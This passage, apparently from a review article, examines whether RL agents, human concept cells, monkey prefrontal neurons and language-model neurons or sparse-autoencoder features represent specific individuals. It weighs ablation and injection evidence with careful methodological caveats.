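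They then replaced the heatmap with zeros to test whether the finished agent relied on it, and found that the agent relied on it more when it could see less. On one map, where each player's fair share of the food was 3.5 items, an agent that could see only two squares around itself dropped from an average of 3.33 items to 2.23, about half an item below an agent that had never had the module. An agent that could see five squares dropped only from 3.50 to 3.02.

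The heatmap helped little against an opponent that reacted to the agent's movements, since the agent already had information about where it was going. It also helped little where food was plentiful, because the agent could get another item nearby if the opponent took one.

Some of the module's benefit came from making training more stable. Under a learning rule that made training unstable, agents with the module did better than agents without it, and sometimes kept nearly all of that advantage when the heatmap was replaced with zeros. In one such case, the lead shrank only from 0.48 items to 0.44, so the finished agent hardly needed the module's predictions. Someone who only compared agents with and without the module would have attributed the whole difference to predicting the opponent. These results come from three training runs per condition, and the zeros may have hurt the agent partly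 because they were an unfamiliar input.

A badly chosen opponent-modeling module can be worse than none. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues tested an existing method that models an opponent through future states of the game. It did well when agents gathered food in full view, but in a chase game where the agent could see only nearby opponents, it sometimes did worse than using no opponent model. The differences between methods generally grew as the opponents became more varied.

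An agent can also have an accurate model of its partner and fail to act on it in time. Goel and colleagues call this the belief-action gap. Suppose an agent is fetching a bowl to serve the soup when its partner starts serving instead. The agent correctly updates its estimate of what the partner is doing, but keeps fetching the bowl. A probe would find a correct, current model, yet ablating that model at that moment might not change what the agent does. The researchers narrowed the gap by making the agent reconsider its plan whenever the partner's actions contradicted its previous estimate.

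### Changing partners midway

The learner in the kitchen may have a model of this partner, or only of a type of partner. The researchers trained a learner on games in which the partner sometimes changed once, then tested it on 600-step games with a change at step 300. The first partner was fast with ingredients and slow at serving, and the second was the reverse. After the change, soup production recovered, and the learner shifted its partner's work from mostly preparing ingredients to mostly serving. Its hidden states moved towards those from games in which a partner had the second set of speeds throughout.

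This shows that the learner adapts, but the partner's identity and behaviour changed together. To separate them, suppose the learner has played with two partners, one in a red hat and one in a blue hat. Both are equally fast with ingredients, but Red serves quickly and Blue serves slowly. An analyst then tracks the part of the learner's hidden state that seems to represent serving speed.

| Midway through the game | If the state follows the individual | If the state follows current behaviour |
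|---|---|---|
| Blue replaces Red while both would be preparing ingredients | Changes before Blue serves | Changes only after Blue serves |
| Blue replaces Red but serves at Red's speed for a while | Changes at first, then adjusts | Stays the same |
| Red returns after a spell with Blue | Returns to Red's value at once | Returns only after Red serves |

A final control would be to put Red's hat on Blue. If the learner still treats Blue as Red after several slow deliveries, it is probably tracking the hat.

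The existing Overcooked partners can't support this test because they all use the same two networks, one for each job, and differ only in their waiting times. Two partners with the same waits are therefore identical in the game. The learner also had little reason to remember an individual, since no partner left and came back within a game. Its hidden states after the change suggest that it tracked the current partner's speeds, a description that would fit anyone with those speeds. But this evidence comes from a two-dimensional map of the 128 numbers, which could miss a remaining trace of the first partner.

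ToMnet would handle an unannounced change of partner badly. Its character vector is a sum over episodes, so five episodes from one agent and five from another would give a blend of the two. A sum does not depend on order, so the vector could not show when the change happened or which agent was present now.

An agent that is given its opponent's identity may not use it. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) gave agents playing the prisoner's dilemma a code identifying their opponent. The code sharply reduced cooperation when agents could see only one past round, but its effect became insignificant as the visible history grew longer. Perhaps an opponent's identity adds little once an agent can see enough of that opponent's past moves.

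A model of an individual should also be useful outside the game in which it formed. If Blue serves slowly because of a bad knee, a learner with a model of Blue should predict slow deliveries in a warehouse too. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) notes that most work on partner models stays within a single task, and very little tries to transfer what a system has learned about one individual to other tasks. Some methods only identify which type a partner belongs to, from a list of types with known ways of playing. Such a system could choose the right type every time and still be unable to distinguish two partners of that type.

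## Brain cells that respond to one person

Some single cells in the human brain respond to a particular person or object whether it appears as a picture or as a word, so neuroscientists call them concept cells. They are the best-known evidence that one component can be both selective about who or what it responds to and invariant to how that person or object is presented.

Researchers can record such cells only because some patients need electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Rey, Ison and colleagues (2014) explain in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* that drugs fail to control seizures in about a quarter of people with epilepsy. Surgeons can sometimes remove the tissue where the seizures begin. If scans can't locate that tissue, they implant electrodes deep in the brain and monitor the patient for a few days to a couple of weeks. The electrodes often go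 into the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and the amygdala and is important for memory. A bundle of wires, each 40 micrometres thick, runs through the electrode and sticks out a few millimetres at the tip, where it picks up electrical spikes from nearby cells.

One wire usually picks up spikes from several cells, so software sorts the spikes by their shape. In one 16-minute recording, a wire picked up 17,439 spikes. One cell produced 4% of them and responded to a picture of Vladimir Putin, while another produced 1% and responded to the Taj Mahal. The Taj Mahal response was invisible until the software separated the cells. When the software can't separate them, researchers treat the mixture as one "unit", so a unit that responds to two people may be two cells that each respond to one.

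To find out what each cell responds to, researchers run a screening session. The patient looks at about 100 pictures of celebrities, relatives, landmarks and animals on a laptop. Each picture appears for one second, six times in total, and the patient presses a key to say whether it shows a person. The researchers then look for pictures that made a cell fire far above its resting rate. Within a few hours, they can test that cell again with new pictures of the person it responded to.

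### Seven pictures of Jennifer Aniston

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, used this method with eight patients. One cell in the hippocampus responded to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston alone and to none of the 80 other pictures in the session. It produced about five spikes when she appeared alone and was otherwise nearly silent. Surprisingly, it did not respond to pictures of her with the actor Brad Pitt.

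The researchers scored each cell by the chance that a randomly chosen picture of one person produces more spikes than a randomly chosen picture of anything else, so 0.5 means no preference. The Aniston cell scored a perfect 1.00. As a control, the researchers calculated the same score for 99 random sets of seven pictures, and all of them scored lower.

A cell in another patient responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and images of her in costume as Catwoman, but not to other images of Catwoman. It also responded to her written name. Another unit responded to pictures of both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had mistaken the temple for the opera house, so the unit was responding to what the patient thought the pictures showed.

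Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture. Of those, 51 responded consistently to different pictures of the same thing, and for 38 of the 51 that thing was a person. Only eight units responded to both a person and that person's written name, and to no other name.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues also tested spoken names in *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2009). *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes two of the results. A cell in one patient's hippocampus fired in response to three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey, her written name, and a computer voice saying her name. A cell in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex responded in the same way to Saddam Hussein and to nothing else in the session. The Winfrey cell also fired, less strongly, in response to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. It may have represented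 Winfrey slightly imprecisely, or it may have represented something the patient thought the two women had in common.

### From 1,415 units to 86 concept cells

Some researchers now require a cell to respond to both picture and name before they call it a concept neuron. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, recorded 1,415 units in 17 patients. After a morning screening with 100 to 150 pictures, they chose up to 12 that had produced a response and wrote a short story around them for the patient to memorise. They tested the units again that evening and the next morning, using only the pictures from the story and the matching written names.

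In these later tests, 339 units responded to at least one picture. The researchers excluded 25 that responded to more than one, which left 314 "selective" units. Of these, 86 also responded to the written name, and only these 86 count as concept cells. The gap between selective units and concept cells is largest in the parahippocampal cortex, an area next to the hippocampus that is active when people look at scenes. It had the most selective units, 123, but only 15 of them responded to the name. In the hippocampus, 31 of the 98 selective units did.

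One ingredient of the test for a response was a selectivity index, which compares the average number of spikes for one picture with those for the others:

selectivity = (spikes for this picture − mean for the other pictures) / standard deviation for the other pictures.

If the other pictures average 1 spike with a standard deviation of 0.5, a picture that produces 4 spikes scores 6. But the comparison includes only the other pictures in the story, at most 11. The index can therefore show that a cell responds more strongly to the patient's brother than to a favourite actress and a few other people and things, but not that it responds more strongly to him than to everyone else the patient knows.

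Niediek and colleagues also warn that any of the units that did not respond, more than 1,000 of their 1,415, might have counted as selective units or concept cells if the patient had seen the right picture. A cell that responds to none of a hundred pictures may not respond to people at all, or it may respond to someone who wasn't pictured, such as a primary school teacher.

### The people nobody showed

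The same gap in testing affects the cells that did respond. Kubska and Kamiński (2021), in *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, report that the Jennifer Aniston cell also fired to a picture of Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. The Kudrow picture was presumably not among the 80 other pictures in the original session, since none of those produced a significant response. Kubska and Kamiński think the cell was probably responding to *Friends*. Showing pictures of the other four main actors would be a good test of that.

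An invented calculation shows why a second person is to be expected. Suppose a patient can recognise 20,000 people and things, and a researcher records 40 cells while showing 100 of them, chosen at random. If each cell responds to k of the 20,000, the chance that a given cell responds to at least one picture is

1 − (1 − k/20,000)¹⁰⁰.

| Things each cell responds to | Chance that a cell responds in the session | Responsive cells expected out of 40 |
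|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.2 |
| 45 | 20% | 8 |
| 100 | 39% | 16 |

If every cell responded to only one person or thing, the researcher would find about one responsive cell every five sessions. Finding eight in a single session would be expected if each cell responded to about 45 people or things. Even then, roughly nine in ten of the responsive cells would respond to exactly one of the 100 pictures and would look perfectly selective. Each of those cells would also respond to about 44 of the 19,900 people or things the patient was not shown.

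Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, made a more careful version of this argument with data from 34 real sessions. The sessions averaged 42 units and 88 pictures, and about eight units responded in each. They estimated that a cell responds to around 0.54% of the things a person recognises, or between 50 and 150 of them. That may be somewhat high, because by their calculation it predicts about 16 responsive units in a typical session, twice as many as they found.

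The estimate also depends on assumptions that researchers can't check from the recordings. Patients see pictures of people they know well, which are more likely to produce a response than a random sample. Most cells near an electrode are also silent during a session, so researchers never count them. In the invented example, suppose there were 25 cells in range for every one the researcher detected, and all of them could respond to something. Then only 8 cells in 1,000 responded, and k falls from 45 to between one and two. Waydo and colleagues raise another possibility, which is that the cells represent a few hundred things that are currently familiar or recent. A cell might then respond to only one or a few of them. If the detected cells are typical and the pool is everything the patient can recognise, a cell that seems to prefer one person very probably responds to others, but neither condition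 is certain.

### Grandmother cells

In the 1960s, the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin imagined a cell that responds to one's grandmother. In the strictest version, one cell represents one person and nothing else. *Sparse but not 'Grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe* (2008) rejects that description. "Sparse" means that only a small fraction of cells respond to any one person, and each cell responds to only a small fraction of people and things. Even so, Waydo and colleagues' figures imply that between two and five million of the about one billion cells in the medial temporal lobes respond to a typical picture.

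In 2005, Quian Quiroga and colleagues gave three reasons to doubt that any of their cells represented just one thing. Some cells responded to two people. A half-hour session covers very little of what a person knows. And if a cell did respond to only one person, finding that person so quickly would be a remarkable coincidence.

*An extension of the localist representation theory* argues instead that grandmother cells are widely used in the brain, and cites the Winfrey and Hussein cells among its evidence. The two sides partly disagree about the definition. The Hussein cell is a good candidate if a grandmother cell only has to signal a meaningful concept by itself. But if it must also be the only cell that responds to Hussein, and respond to nobody else, no recording of a few dozen cells could confirm that it is a grandmother cell.

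Rey, De Falco and colleagues (2018), in *Encoding of long-term associations through neural unitization*, found cells that responded to several stimuli, most of them associated. One patient had a cell that responded to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda, and another had a cell that responded to both Prince William and Kate Middleton a month before their wedding. A cell can also start responding to a newly associated stimulus within a session. Kubska and Kamiński describe an experiment that used composite pictures, such as one of Aniston at the Eiffel Tower. After a few viewings, a cell that had responded only to the person began to respond to the place as well. This makes it harder to say whom a cell is about, because its responses can change while researchers are testing it.

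### A tie and a strawberry

A cell may also respond to a picture other than its usual one because the patient is thinking about the usual one. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, showed 12 patients pairs of pictures and asked questions such as which object was bigger or which one they liked better. One cell responded most strongly to a picture of a tie. When the patient saw the tie first and then compared it with a strawberry, the cell fired in response to the strawberry too.

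Of the 61 concept neurons the researchers identified, 33 behaved like this. The extra response came about 400 milliseconds later than the response to the preferred picture. Two control conditions kept the same sequence of pictures but removed the comparison between them. In one, the patient only counted red crosses shown between the pictures, and in the other, the patient compared each picture with a third object named in the question. When the tie came first in these conditions, the cells no longer responded to the picture that followed it. But when the question named the tie, roughly a quarter to a third of the cells fired in response to both pictures that followed, although neither showed a tie.

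The controls suggest that the cell still concerned the tie and fired whenever the patient had to think about it, even though counting only the pictures that made it fire would make it seem less selective than it had at first. Similarly, a cell for Bob might fire to a picture of Carol because the patient is thinking about Bob while comparing the two. Even the Aniston cell could have fired to Kudrow's picture because it reminded the patient of Aniston. A delayed response to Kudrow would support that explanation.

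These neurons passed a weak test of selectivity, since each only had to prefer one picture out of four and respond more strongly to questions that named it. The comparison between conditions is more informative than the label "concept neuron" because it used the same cells and pictures throughout.

### Two good partners and a bad one

Experiments on monkeys come closer to the cooking game, because the animals have to deal with a partner. In *Social Agent Identity Cells in the Prefrontal Cortex of Interacting Groups*, Báez-Mendoza, Mastrobattista and colleagues (2021) recorded cells in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, while three rhesus macaques interacted. The cells' activity reflected which other monkey was involved, what it did and what came of it. According to Massachusetts General Hospital (2021), where the researchers worked, the monkeys were less likely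 to return favours when the team disrupted activity in this area. This is evidence that the area contributes to the behaviour, but the disruption affected the whole area, so it can't show that the monkeys relied on cells for a particular partner.

Di Bello, Falcone and Genovesio (2024), in *Simultaneous oscillatory encoding of "hot" and "cold" information during social interactions*, found no sign of a partner's identity in the medial prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys took turns at a task with three people. Two of these people almost always chose correctly, which earned the monkey a reward, and the third always chose wrongly. While the monkey watched a partner play, the recordings differed between the third person and the other two, but not between those two.

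Di Bello and colleagues give several possible reasons why their result differs from the earlier one. They recorded from a different area, and the partners were humans rather than other monkeys. The partner sat beside the monkey, where their face was hard to see, and the two good partners played almost identically, so the monkeys may never have noticed that these were two different people. The monkeys also had little to gain from telling the good partners apart, as with two Overcooked partners that have the same waiting times.

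The type of recording may matter just as much. Di Bello and colleagues measured field potentials, which combine the electrical activity of many cells. If a few cells respond to one partner and their neighbours respond to other things, the combined signal may hardly change. Single cells can also distinguish agents without identifying individuals. In *Neural activity in macaque medial frontal cortex represents others' choices*, almost half of 273 cells responded differently depending on whether the monkey or its human partner was acting. These cells may only distinguish the monkey's own actions from anyone else's.

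### A cell that no one can switch off

None of these experiments silenced a concept cell to see what the patient could no longer do. Researchers can still rule out some explanations for a cell's firing by keeping the picture the same while changing how the patient perceives it. Rey and colleagues describe experiments that flashed pictures so briefly that patients recognised them only some of the time. The cells fired when the patient recognised the person and stayed silent otherwise, even though the picture and its duration were identical. Another experiment blended the faces of Whoopi Goldberg and Bob Marley. A cell that responded more to Goldberg's face than to Marley's responded strongly to the blend when the patient saw it as Goldberg, but not when the patient saw it as Marley.

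The cells can also fire without a picture of their person. In the sleep study, patients recalled their story, and concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more in the five seconds before the matching picture appeared. A detector for Bob's face would not do this, but a cell that represented Bob's unpaid debt might, if the patient thought of the debt whenever Bob came to mind.

Patients have used such cells to control a computer. They saw a blend of two pictures and made one clearer by changing the firing of the cells that responded to the pictures. This shows that the cells carry usable information and that a patient can influence them at will. However, the computer used that information, so the experiment doesn't show how the rest of the patient's brain uses it.

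The timing of the cells' responses and the effects of brain damage suggest what the cells do. Concept cells typically respond about 300 milliseconds after a picture appears. In monkeys, cells in the visual areas that feed into the same region respond after about 100 milliseconds. Niediek and colleagues think that the person has already been recognised by the time a concept cell responds, and that the cell acts as a pointer to what the patient knows about them. People who have lost parts of both medial temporal lobes can generally still perceive pictures, but they have trouble forming new memories. The Aniston cell therefore probably did not enable the patient to recognise Aniston in a picture, but it may have helped the patient remember having seen her.

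Silencing that one cell would probably have had no visible effect, because millions of others may also respond to her. To repeat the test with Bob and Carol, a researcher would have to silence most of the cells that respond to Bob and spare those that respond to Carol. Neighbouring cells often respond to unrelated things, so even a precise injury would affect both groups. Researchers can run such a test on the artificial neurons named after these cells.

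## Single neurons in language models tied to a named person

Anyone with a copy of a language model can switch off one of its neurons and see what information the model loses, which nobody has done with a concept cell in a patient. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* describes a similar experiment on seven models. The researchers looked for neurons that respond to a single entity, meaning a named person, place or other thing. They reversed each neuron's activation to see which questions the model could no longer answer, then activated the neuron at a point in the text with no name. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, 74 of the 200 neurons passed both tests. It is less clear that the neurons represent people and not just names.

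### Trump, Spider-Man and *Friends*

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, had already found that CLIP, an image model OpenAI trained to match pictures with text, has neurons that resemble concept cells. These neurons responded to the same subject in photographs, drawings and images of its written name. One responded to Donald Trump, the only person for whom the researchers found a neuron in every version of CLIP.

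The neurons were not very selective. Goh and colleagues report that the Trump neuron also fired, more weakly, for Mike Pence, and The Decoder adds that the Obama neuron fired for Michelle Obama. No neuron was specific to Jennifer Aniston, but a neuron for *Friends* responded to her. Kubska and Kamiński suspect the same of the original Aniston cell. OpenAI describes a Spider-Man neuron that also responded to real spiders and to the word "spider", so it seems to mix the character with part of his name.

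CLIP could often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, even though the researchers found no neuron for the city. Similarly, a network might have information about Bob even if a search finds no neuron for him.

### How the search chose a neuron

A neuron of the kind at issue here detects a pattern in the residual stream and adds a fixed pattern of its own in response. If a is the neuron's activation and w is its output pattern, then

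stream(new) = stream(old) + a·w.

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* calls a neuron an entity cell if it detects one entity and its output helps the model retrieve facts about that entity. To find candidates, the researchers gave the model short prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name.

Some neurons are always more active than others, so the researchers first compared each activation with the neuron's mean μ and standard deviation σ over 399 generic prompts:

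z = (a − μ) / σ.

A z of 8 means that the activation is eight standard deviations above the neuron's usual level. They then gave each neuron a stability score for the entity:

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z).

Suppose two invented neurons both respond to Trump's name.

| Neuron | Mean z | Standard deviation of z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 64 |
| B | 9 | 4.5 | 18 |

Neuron B responds more strongly on average, but its response depends heavily on whether the prompt concerns Trump's role, age or reputation. Neuron A responds about equally to all three and scores higher, which suits a search for a neuron tied to the person rather than to one fact about him.

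Because the score squares the mean, a neuron that the name strongly suppresses scores as high as one that it strongly activates. The score also doesn't compare Trump with anyone else, so a neuron that responded to every famous name could rank first in every search. The paper's tables show that this didn't happen, as they list 197 different neurons for the 200 entities.

An earlier method seems to have had this problem. *Darkness Visible* (2026) repeated a 2022 search for "knowledge neurons", which supposedly store individual facts, on 20 prompts about unrelated things. Eight neurons each turned up for at least 16 of the 20 prompts. Switching off the top 20 neurons for a prompt *raised* the probability of the right answer by eight percentage points on average, so they can hardly have been storing that answer.

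The small number of prompts is a more serious concern. The entity-cell paper lists 100 attributes for its prompts but, according to its limitations section, used only two prompts per entity. A standard deviation from two readings can be tiny by chance. If a neuron's two z values are 3.00 and 3.02, the standard deviation is 0.01 and S is about 900, far higher than neuron A's. With about half a million neurons to search, some will score well by luck, so a high score is only a reason to test a neuron further.

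The 200 entities came from PopQA, a collection of questions about people, places, films and other subjects. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the top neurons were in layers 0 to 5, even though the search covered all 28 layers. Chance alone would have spread them more evenly.

### Reversing the Obama neuron

The top neuron for Barack Obama is number 10,941 in layer 2. The researchers multiplied its activation by a factor α, which they lowered in steps from 1 (no change) to −3, and measured how well the model still recalled facts about Obama. They scaled the scores using the model's normal recall, set to 1, and its recall when an unfamiliar name replaces Obama's. At α = −3, recall for Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall for Trump stayed at 0.996.

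Setting α to −3 is a stronger intervention than switching the neuron off. The neuron normally adds a·w to the stream. At an α of 0 it adds nothing, and at −3 it subtracts 3a·w, which leaves the stream 4a·w away from its normal value, four times the change from switching the neuron off. The result shows that pushing the stream hard in the opposite direction ruins recall of Obama, but not how much the model would lose if the neuron were only switched off.

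Trump's score also doesn't rule out crude damage as the reason for Obama's lost facts. If the neuron is almost inactive at Trump's name, multiplying its activation by −3 changes almost nothing there, whatever the neuron does. The comparison is still good evidence that the neuron responds selectively. A stricter control would subtract the same 4a·w from the stream in questions about Trump. Another would reverse a different neuron that is just as active at Obama's name.

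The researchers applied the ablation check to all 200 neurons. A neuron passed if reversing it caused a substantial loss for its own entity without making the model's output collapse.

| Type of entity | Passed | Tested | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 26 | 48 | 54% |
| Locations | 56 | 82 | 68% |
| Organisations | 4 | 6 | 67% |
| Other, mostly films and television | 45 | 64 | 70% |
| All | 131 | 200 | 66% |

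People did worst, and even 26 is a generous count, because five of the 26 are bare first names (David, Francis, Jacob, Paul and Peter) and three are gods (Krishna, Rama and Thor). The question set may refer to a particular Paul, but a prompt such as "The origin of Paul" gives the model only a name that millions of people share. All five first names passed, while George Washington, Mark Twain and Muhammad Ali failed, so a name evidently doesn't have to identify one individual to pass the check.

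All 16 of the top neurons in layer 0 failed, including those for George W. Bush and James VI and I. Attention has added information from earlier tokens only once before a neuron in this first layer runs, so some of these neurons may respond mainly to the last token of the name, which for James is just "I".

### Obama's wife, without Obama

The next test asked whether a neuron could supply an identity by itself. The researchers took a question such as "Who is the spouse of Barack Obama?" and replaced the name with X. At X, they first gave the model an average of its activations for many entities, so that it would treat X as an entity of no particular kind. They then set the Obama neuron to

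a = m + α(v − m),

where m is the neuron's average activation across entities and v is its activation for Obama. Here α sets how far the researchers push the neuron from average towards Obama, and beyond.

The researchers tested the 131 neurons that had passed the ablation check, asking two questions about each entity. They counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's five most probable next tokens. Even with the real name in place, the model answered only 109 of the 262 questions correctly. Of those 109, it answered 2 (1.8%) correctly when X had only the average activations, 69 (63.3%) when the researchers added the right neuron, and 2 (1.8%) when they added another entity's neuron.

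They also scored entities by probability. An entity passed if the right neuron restored at least 30% of the probability the answer had with the real name and clearly beat both controls. Of the 131 entities, 74 passed with one neuron and only 75 with the top five.

The gap between 63.3% and 1.8% is large, but the researchers tried nine values of α from 1 to 200 for each entity and kept whichever worked best. Suppose a neuron's average activation is 0.1 and its activation for Obama is 4.1. An α of 1 sets it to 4.1, its normal level for Obama, but an α of 200 sets it to 800.1, which no ordinary text would produce. A success at 200 would show that the neuron's output can push the model towards Obama, but not that its usual activity is enough to do so. Choosing the best of nine attempts also inflates the success rate. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend a single fixed α for future work.

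Scoring only the first token also makes the test easier. If the answer is "George VI", any George counts as correct. The researchers also mention lexical priming, in which the neuron makes certain words more likely without the model retrieving the fact. An Obama neuron might raise the probability of "Michelle", "Hawaii" and "Democratic" whatever the question. "Michelle" could then reach the top five for the question about his wife even if the neuron carried only a loose association. Researchers could check for this by measuring whether "Hawaii" rises just as much for that question. If only "Michelle" rises for the question about X's wife, and only "Hawaii" for the question about where X was born, the neuron is probably supplying an identity that the rest of the model can use.

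### Helen of Troy and Troy

If the Obama neuron is about the man, it should respond however the text refers to him. The researchers repeated their search with misspellings and other variants of "Barack Obama", and most led to the same neuron. "FBI" and the bureau's full name also shared a neuron, as did "Paris" in several writing systems, so these neurons don't depend on one exact string of tokens. The acronym and translation tests used an agency and a city, though, not a person, and all the variants were forms of a name.

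The paper's tables contain evidence that some neurons respond to a word in a name rather than to the person or thing named. Helen of Troy and the city of Troy have the same top neuron, which passes the ablation check for Troy but fails it for Helen, so the search for Helen seems to have found a neuron for the word "Troy". Madrid shares a neuron with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Japan shares one with the Empire of Japan. In each pair, both names end in the same word, and the researchers measured activations at the end of the name.

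Mexico and New Mexico also end in the same word, but they have different top neurons. Attention can bring information from "New" to the position of "Mexico", so a neuron there can respond to the whole name. The tables contain only four pairs in which one name ends with the other. Three of them share a neuron, but four pairs are too few to estimate how common the problem is. In the Madrid and Japan pairs, the neuron could also represent something the two entities really have in common. The Empire of Japan, for example, was an earlier state of the same country.

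Apart from Helen and Troy, the 48 people on the list include no pair that could distinguish a neuron for a person from a neuron for a name, because no two of them share a surname. Comparing Obama with Trump, for example, can't show whether a neuron responds to Barack Obama or to the word "Obama". Better comparisons are easy to construct, especially for Obama, which is also the name of a town in Japan.

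| Text | If the neuron follows the word "Obama" | If the neuron follows the man |
|---|---|---|
| "Michelle Obama" | Active | Inactive or weakly active |
| "Obama, a fishing town in Japan" | Active | Inactive |
| "Barack" | Inactive | Active |
| "the 44th US president" | Inactive | Active |

The last row is a hard test for a neuron in layer 2, because the model may need more layers to identify the person described. If the neuron does not activate on the description but the model still answers questions about Obama, then the model has another way to retrieve its information about him. The neuron would be one way to retrieve that information, for texts that use his name.

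### Six other models

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the version trained further to follow instructions, had the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 of its neurons passed the ablation check. This shows that the neurons persist through extra training, but it isn't an independent replication, because the second model started from the first one's weights. In Qwen3-8B, a newer model from the same family, the top neurons were again in early layers, but the causal effects were weaker. The comparison of Obama and Trump was noisy in that model, so the researchers also presented a clearer comparison of London and Paris.

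The results were even weaker in the four models from other families. The table shows how many neurons passed the ablation check, how many of those also passed the injection test, and how often a variant of a name led to the same neuron.

| Model | Passed ablation, of 200 | Also passed injection | Same neuron for name variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 50% |
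| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 40% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 30% |

OLMo did best on injection, but in its Obama test the ablation also lowered recall for the control, so the effect was not specific to one person. The researchers suggest that differences in training data may explain why Qwen2.5 stands out. An analyst looking for Bob in a new model can't assume it has a neuron for him.

The closest outside evidence came two months later, from a study that did not test entity cells directly. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) asked which layers have to process a name before the model can state a fact about that person. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and froze the stream at the name after a chosen layer, so that every later layer received the same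 numbers there. The earliest layer at which the model still gave the right answer, "German" in this example, was on average 4.6 in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen3. In both studies, therefore, the important processing of a name happens early in the network.

They disagree more about how compact that processing is. Hochman and colleagues next fed some layers activations from a run about Bill Gates, to see which layers were unnecessary for the answer about Merkel. The answer typically depended on several layers, though often not consecutive ones. In more than 80% of cases, they could also find a second, deeper set of layers that produced the same answer. They could decode the full name from the stream along the main route in only 12.9% of cases in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen3. One would expect higher rates if a model first formed a clear representation of the person's identity and then used it to retrieve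 facts.

An entity cell could still start a process that takes several layers to finish. Such a process might also explain Llama's poor injection results, because activating one neuron may not be enough when several layers must contribute. Both of these models had weaker entity cells than Qwen2.5, so the findings don't contradict the best results. Hochman and colleagues add that the deeper routes may play no part in ordinary processing, since the team observed them only by intervening.

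### Features for Thatcher and Kobe Bryant

A model may also represent a person as a direction across many neurons, with no single neuron for them. Since 2024, the best-known examples have come from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a model's activations h as a sum of a few directions from a very long list:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

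Here b is a constant, each d is a direction, and each f is the strength of that direction, which is never negative. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the total strength of the directions, so most strengths are zero for any given token. At the word "Thatcher", for example, the active directions might be one for Margaret Thatcher, one for British politics and one for surnames. Researchers don't choose in advance what the directions, which they call features, will represent. They label them after training by reading the texts that activate them.

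Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on a middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. They found features for Thatcher, Abraham Lincoln, Amelia Earhart, Albert Einstein and Rosalind Franklin, which responded to descriptions of the person as well as to the name. According to Anthropic, features for entities also respond to images and to many languages. No one has shown that the Obama neuron responds to such a wide range of inputs.

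Most features don't match any single neuron. In a random sample, 82% of features had no neuron in any earlier layer whose activity correlated with theirs above 0.3, so a search through single neurons would probably have missed them.

Person features aren't fully selective either. They also respond to relevant historical context, so a feature for Franklin may be active in a passage about the discovery of DNA that concerns someone else. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming features after the texts that activate them most strongly. Its example is Anthropic's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which is mostly active on text unrelated to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues also found that features become less specific at weaker activations, but point out that strong activations affect the model's output most.

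A feature can be selective for a name even when the name doesn't refer to anyone. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) trained a small autoencoder on 2,000 made-up sentences in which one person gives something to another. For each of the 16 first names used, at least one feature responded very differently depending on whether that person was giving or receiving. The sentences describe no particular Mary, and the correlation doesn't show that the model uses such a feature to keep track of her, but an analyst who relied on correlation would still label it "Mary is the recipient".

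Whether a person has a feature depends partly on the size of the autoencoder. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them, even with their largest autoencoder. They estimate that something mentioned once in a billion tokens would need an autoencoder with about a billion working features. Most private individuals are mentioned less often than that. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) shows that larger autoencoders find features that smaller ones miss, and that features from a large autoencoder often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one. A feature for Einstein might split into physicist, German and famous. An analyst could then reasonably describe the model as having either one component for Einstein or three that it combines to represent him.

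Templeton and colleagues tested one person's feature by ablation. They gave the model the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and switched off each active feature in turn. The five features whose removal most reduced the model's preference for Sacramento over Albany were those for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When they changed the sentence to be about his team's biggest rival, the Bryant and Lakers features still had the largest effects, but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect. The Bryant feature therefore contributed to two unrelated answers, which a feature for "Sacramento" would not do.

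The researchers call this a somewhat cherry-picked example. It also doesn't show that the feature is specific to Bryant, because both answers would be the same for any other Lakers player. Asking about Bryant's birthplace or daughters, with a teammate as the control, would test that.

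## Tracing the connections from a name to what the model says

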